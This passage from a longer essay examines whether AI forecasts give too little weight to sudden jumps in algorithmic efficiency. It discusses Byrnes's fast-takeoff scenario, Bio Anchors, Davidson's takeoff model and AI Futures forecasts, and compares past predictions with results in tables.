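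The steepness of a loss curve is therefore not a reliable sign of whether ability has jumped. This matters for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits for loss and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies under such a limit would push reinforcement learning harder and use the wait to find better training methods. If they saved those methods, one training run could bring several years of progress once the limit was lifted.

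### A new kind of AI that needs little compute

All these gains come from language models, but Steven Byrnes expects the largest jump to come from a different kind of AI. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) revisits a scenario that Yudkowsky and others often discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human intelligence within days, weeks or months. The system gets there by improving itself and needs very little compute.

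Byrnes thinks language models will stop improving before they become truly dangerous, according to the interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. He expects the danger to come from AI that learns more like a brain, through actor-critic reinforcement learning. In this method, one part of the system chooses actions and another predicts how well they will turn out, so the system can learn from each action without waiting for the final result.

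In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives two reasons why progress with such a system would be more sudden. The system would not get its abilities from human-made training data, so developers would not have to spend years collecting and improving data. And if engineers wrote it efficiently, it would need very little compute to go from a blank start to general intelligence, so they could test new versions quickly.

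Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as an H100 chip can. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years. A thousand H100s at full speed would perform that many in about 12 days. Large AI companies have far more than a thousand such chips.

But this assumes that someone has already found the brain's method of learning, and that it works when run a thousand times faster than real time. If the system had to learn by acting in the physical world, it would have to wait for the result of each action. Training would also take much longer if the higher estimates of the brain's computation are right. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, the same thousand chips would need more than three years.

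Whether the jump would be sudden also depends on how good the first working version is. Byrnes describes two schools of thought. According to one, people who try to do something in machine learning soon get close to the most efficient way their data and hardware allow. According to the other, thousands of person-years of work produce a very large collection of improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

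Byrnes mostly belongs to the first school, whose view would mean that a new kind of AI could approach its full power soon after someone got it to work. He argues that the history of language models supports this view. By his estimate, improvements in learning methods since the Transformer, apart from the correction of the scaling rule, have produced less than a tenfold gain. He calls this weak evidence and says that other cases, such as image recognition, might look different.

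In image recognition, by contrast, Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain over the seven years after AlexNet, which came from a series of better designs. The NanoGPT speedrun also improved through many changes, although the contestants started with a design that researchers had been improving for years. Gains of this size mean that the first version of a new system can be much worse than later ones, but they fall short of the many orders of magnitude that some members of the second school expect.

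### The case for gradual progress

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued with Byrnes about how fast such a change would be. The second school replies that an early brain-like system would probably be inefficient, unreliable and hard to train, and that researchers would then spend years fixing it while others saw it improve.

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system would be valuable enough to attract investment and change the economy before the better one arrived. For example, before an AI could do all of a company's research, one that could do 80% of it should already be in wide use.

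Byrnes nevertheless loosely associates Christiano with the first school. The premise that people quickly find the efficient way to do something can support either conclusion. It implies that few large improvements remain to be found in a field where thousands of people already work, so progress there should be gradual. But it also implies that the early stage will be short for a kind of AI that hardly anyone has tried.

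Byrnes's claim about training data suggests an answer to Christiano. Language models were useful even when they were weak because they had learned from so much human writing. A system that learned mainly from its own experience would lack that head start, and a version with the abilities of a small child would be worth little to a business. Such systems might therefore attract little investment until they were close to human level.

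The strongest reply is that such a system would have to compete with language models, which already write most of the code at leading laboratories and have solved famous problems in mathematics. Its inventors would see sudden progress if it went from a child's level to an expert's in a month, but the best available AI would not improve until the new system surpassed the language models. The more capable they are by then, the smaller the jump in the best available AI will be, unless the new system keeps improving far beyond them without slowing down.

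Gradual progress can still be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues that people were right to become less confident in a discontinuous jump, but that many of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2008 also support rapid, continuous progress. Greenblatt told Patel and Han that many past improvements in training data look like work that automated researchers could do by trying different data and checking how the model performs. If AI systems made hundreds of such improvements in a few months, efficiency could rise a great deal without depending on any one discovery.

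## Whether forecasts give sudden jumps too little weight

A forecast gives a jump too little weight if it assigns the jump a lower probability than the evidence supports. One surprise can't show this, because events with a 5% probability do sometimes happen. But if forecasters gave jumps a 5% probability in 100 separate cases and 15 of them happened, that would be good evidence of too little weight. No such record exists for AI. The next best test is to check whether the forecasts' calculations rule out large gains that the evidence allows.

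### What a median leaves out

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a 10-fold gain in compute efficiency next year and a 10% chance to a 10,000-fold gain. The median is 10, but the mean is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009

The median would be 10 whether the chance of the larger gain were zero or 49%. An 80% interval also leaves out the larger gain, because the 10th and 90th percentiles are both 10. Yet that gain matters most, since it would let a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP match a 10³⁰ FLOP run that used the old methods.

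The mean can mislead when nearly all of it comes from one unlikely case. If a forecast gives a 90% chance of a tenfold gain in effective compute and a 10% chance of a 10,000-fold gain, the mean is about 1,000-fold. But ability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, and the average gain in orders of magnitude is only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, or a factor of 20. A forecaster who thinks a jump is possible therefore does best to state its probability separately.

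The probability of a jump is hard to check. A decade without one would happen 35% of the time if the true chance were 10% a year, and 82% of the time if it were 2%, so seeing such a decade would favour the lower figure by only 2.3 to 1. AI Impacts' base rates don't settle the question either, because even a 10,000-fold gain is too small to count as a jump by the project's measure.

### How forecasting models represent efficiency

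In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report, known as Bio Anchors, on when someone could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute required, partly from the human brain, and compared it with expected growth in spending, hardware and algorithms, which gave a median date of about 2050. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra came close on spending and on the price of compute but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when later data from Epoch AI showed 200%. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to a 5-fold gain and 200% a year to a 730-fold gain.

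Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, at 30% a year or a halving every 32 months, because researchers could not optimise for it directly and it might need several separate skills. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for just under a third of the error. The rest came from starting with the trend for image recognition, which was slower than the later trend for language models.

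This mistake concerned a steady rate, so it doesn't show that Cotra underestimated jumps. But a fixed rate excludes them. At 1.3× a year, a 10,000-fold gain always takes 35 years. Cotra separately considered the chance of a breakthrough that would make an impossibly large training run feasible. Even so, Alexander reports that the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, blamed the model's overconfidence on its use of single fixed values instead of ranges that change over time.

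In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, progress speeds up as AI takes over research. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the model's main prediction is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran the model with effective compute growing 12× a year, as Epoch AI had measured, instead of about 2.5×. This moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A higher estimate of how much AI research 2024 models could already do moved it to around 2030.

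In the updated central scenario, algorithmic efficiency rises by 6 to 7 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. Smooth equations can therefore produce a gain that would look like a jump to anyone outside the laboratories.

The same is true of Forethought's simulation, in which software doubles repeatedly and only the time per doubling changes. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. With the largest initial speed-up they allow, it doubles about every three days, and at that pace it improves 10,000-fold in less than six weeks.

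Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that software can improve by at most 16 orders of magnitude, which equals 16 years of AI progress at today's pace. It therefore gives 17 years of progress zero probability, however productive the AI researchers are. Davidson and Houlden conclude that a year of progress 30 times faster than today's won't happen without a major change of paradigm, but their upper limit guarantees that result. They acknowledge that assuming smooth trends makes them underestimate the extremes in both directions. AI might discover a completely new way to improve, or current methods might stop working soon after AI takes over research.

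*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, also forecasts effective compute. It emphasizes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If improving taste were the only driver of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, but less time than the last in 38% of the simulations.

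In the model, this kind of acceleration can come only from AI doing research. The model doesn't include a separate probability of a major discovery. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, asks whether it should include a yearly probability that a new paradigm changes the trend.

A later version makes very fast progress less likely, because it includes the time needed to train each new model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes three forecasts of when fully automated coding will arrive, by separately extending the trends in time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because all three gave him nearly the same date. But their agreement does little to rule out a sudden jump, because all three assume that present trends continue and would miss a discovery that broke those trends.

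The range of a long-term forecast can be wide enough to include a sudden jump even if the forecast doesn't model one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects that software efficiency will grow by a factor of between 10³ and 10⁸ by 2035, or roughly 2× to 8× a year over nine years. One year with a 10,000-fold jump and eight years of doubling would multiply efficiency by about 2.6 million, which is well inside that range, so the forecast for 2035 could be right even if the forecast for every earlier year was badly wrong.

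### Possible causes of underpricing

Trend lines have a similar problem because they average past jumps into a steady rate. Suppose efficiency doubles in each of nine years and rises 1,000-fold in the tenth. The average of 3.7× a year gives the right total for the decade, but it is too high for the first nine years and far too low for the tenth. Averaging therefore gives too little weight to a jump in any one year but doesn't underestimate long-run growth.

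Forecasters can also mistake a lasting change for a temporary one. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that AI had improved faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. He thought progress would more likely than not slow in the next year or two. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the fast growth had continued. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had been too cautious about the recent acceleration, though one revision is weak evidence of a general bias.

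Secrecy could also hide jumps from forecasters. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he had private information pointing to earlier dates. In August 2026, his colleague Brendan Halstead warned that the model did not accurately account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", which might cause above-trend progress that year. OpenAI's loss figures, published in November, do show faster progress in pretraining. The forecasters lacked such data in August, but it is unclear whether having it would have improved their forecasts, since METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores.

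Secrecy also hides failures. Alex Paino has said that many innovations look good only at small scale, which suggests that laboratories abandon many promising ideas. If outsiders hear mainly about the successes, they may give breakthroughs too much weight.

Some discoveries look unimportant at first because their benefits grow with scale, as the Transformer's did. Anson Ho suggests the same is true of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and of training for step-by-step reasoning. Both would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important for models like GPT-4 and GPT-5. A forecaster who judged them by small experiments would have dismissed them.

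This is good evidence that large gains can start out looking small. But to turn it into a probability, a forecaster would need to know how many ideas improve with scale and how many fade, as in Paino's experience, and no laboratory has published such a count.

Compute may also attract too much attention because it is easy to measure. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck, which let her focus the forecast on something concrete. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on the model's estimate of algorithmic progress, and that estimate had the largest error. The blogger nostalgebraist had criticized the estimate for resting on one paper about image classifiers.

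This explanation has the best support for 2020, but it applies less to recent work. In most simulations of the AI Futures model, software contributes more than half of the progress toward human-level AI.

### How past forecasts turned out

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking people to predict how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 forecasters with what happened.

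| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

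The forecasters came close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and were too high on SWE-bench. FrontierMath is a useful case because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, though forecasters who answered later could take this jump into account.

Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was months out of date. But even if they had known the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, and assumed threefold growth, they would have predicted only $19 billion. Revenue is also the only measure in the table without a maximum. A test score can't rise far above a forecast of 88%, so scores are poor evidence of whether people underestimate very large gains.

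Most of the forecasters were fairly new to AI. Half the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and they forecast about as well as those who expected it later. None of the questions were about compute efficiency, so the survey gives only indirect evidence about jumps in it.

*AI 2027*, which described AI speeding up its own development, made the opposite error. Its authors' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures used. People who expected AI to accelerate sharply were therefore too early, but by less than it first appeared.

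Predictions of a break with existing methods have a mixed record. Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's report partly because he expected a new paradigm to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such change had happened by early 2026 and that Cotra had mostly been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that models which use more compute to answer were just the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. One reader commenting there estimates that this change gave about two years of progress at almost no cost, but adds that using it further soon becomes expensive. Two years is too small to count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard.

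Software can improve steadily for a long time. Cotra's report cites evidence that, on fixed hardware, the time to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold in 21 years. Cotra also cites a study of six other kinds of algorithm, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

But researchers fitted those trends when they already knew which ones had continued. Forecasts made in advance are a better test, and their record is more mixed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used a similar method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s, which now looks much more reasonable. In the paper's view, extending trends has worked better than intuition alone. Its rule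 of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it already has, so a trend that began in 2024 would be a poor basis for a forecast of 2035.

### The probabilities that forecasters give

Several forecasters give substantial probabilities to very fast progress once AI does most of the research.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | 5 OOMs of software progress in a year | about 15% |
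| Davidson and Houlden | At least 10 years of AI progress within one year | about 20% |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 10 years of AI progress within four months | about 10% |
| AI Futures model, with Lifland's settings | From automated coding to superintelligence in under a year | 26% |
| Lifland's own judgement | The same | 30% |

AI Futures defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task, by twice the margin by which those experts outperform the median professional. Lifland raised the model's figure slightly, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

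Ho is more cautious than Davidson and Houlden. They count five orders of magnitude as five years of AI progress, which they must consider more likely than the ten years in the table.

Ho's two estimates also show how much depends on whether AI has taken over the research. His 80% interval for current progress is 2× to 50× a year. If someone misread that interval as a forecast of next year's gain and fitted a bell curve to it on a logarithmic scale, a 10,000-fold gain would have a probability of about one in 50 million. Yet Ho gives a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a world with automated AI research.

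That 15% applies only if AI takes over research in time. If the chance of that were 20%, this route would add 3 percentage points (0.2 × 0.15) to the overall chance of such a gain next year.

Forecasters therefore allow for sudden gains that follow from automated research. None of the recent forecasting models includes a probability for a comparable discovery made while people still do most of the work, so this is the kind of jump that forecasts most likely give too little weight. Kokotajlo's idea of a yearly chance of a new paradigm would supply the missing probability. That chance is hard to estimate because the history of language models contains only one well-measured discovery on the scale of the Transformer, and its benefits took years to appear.
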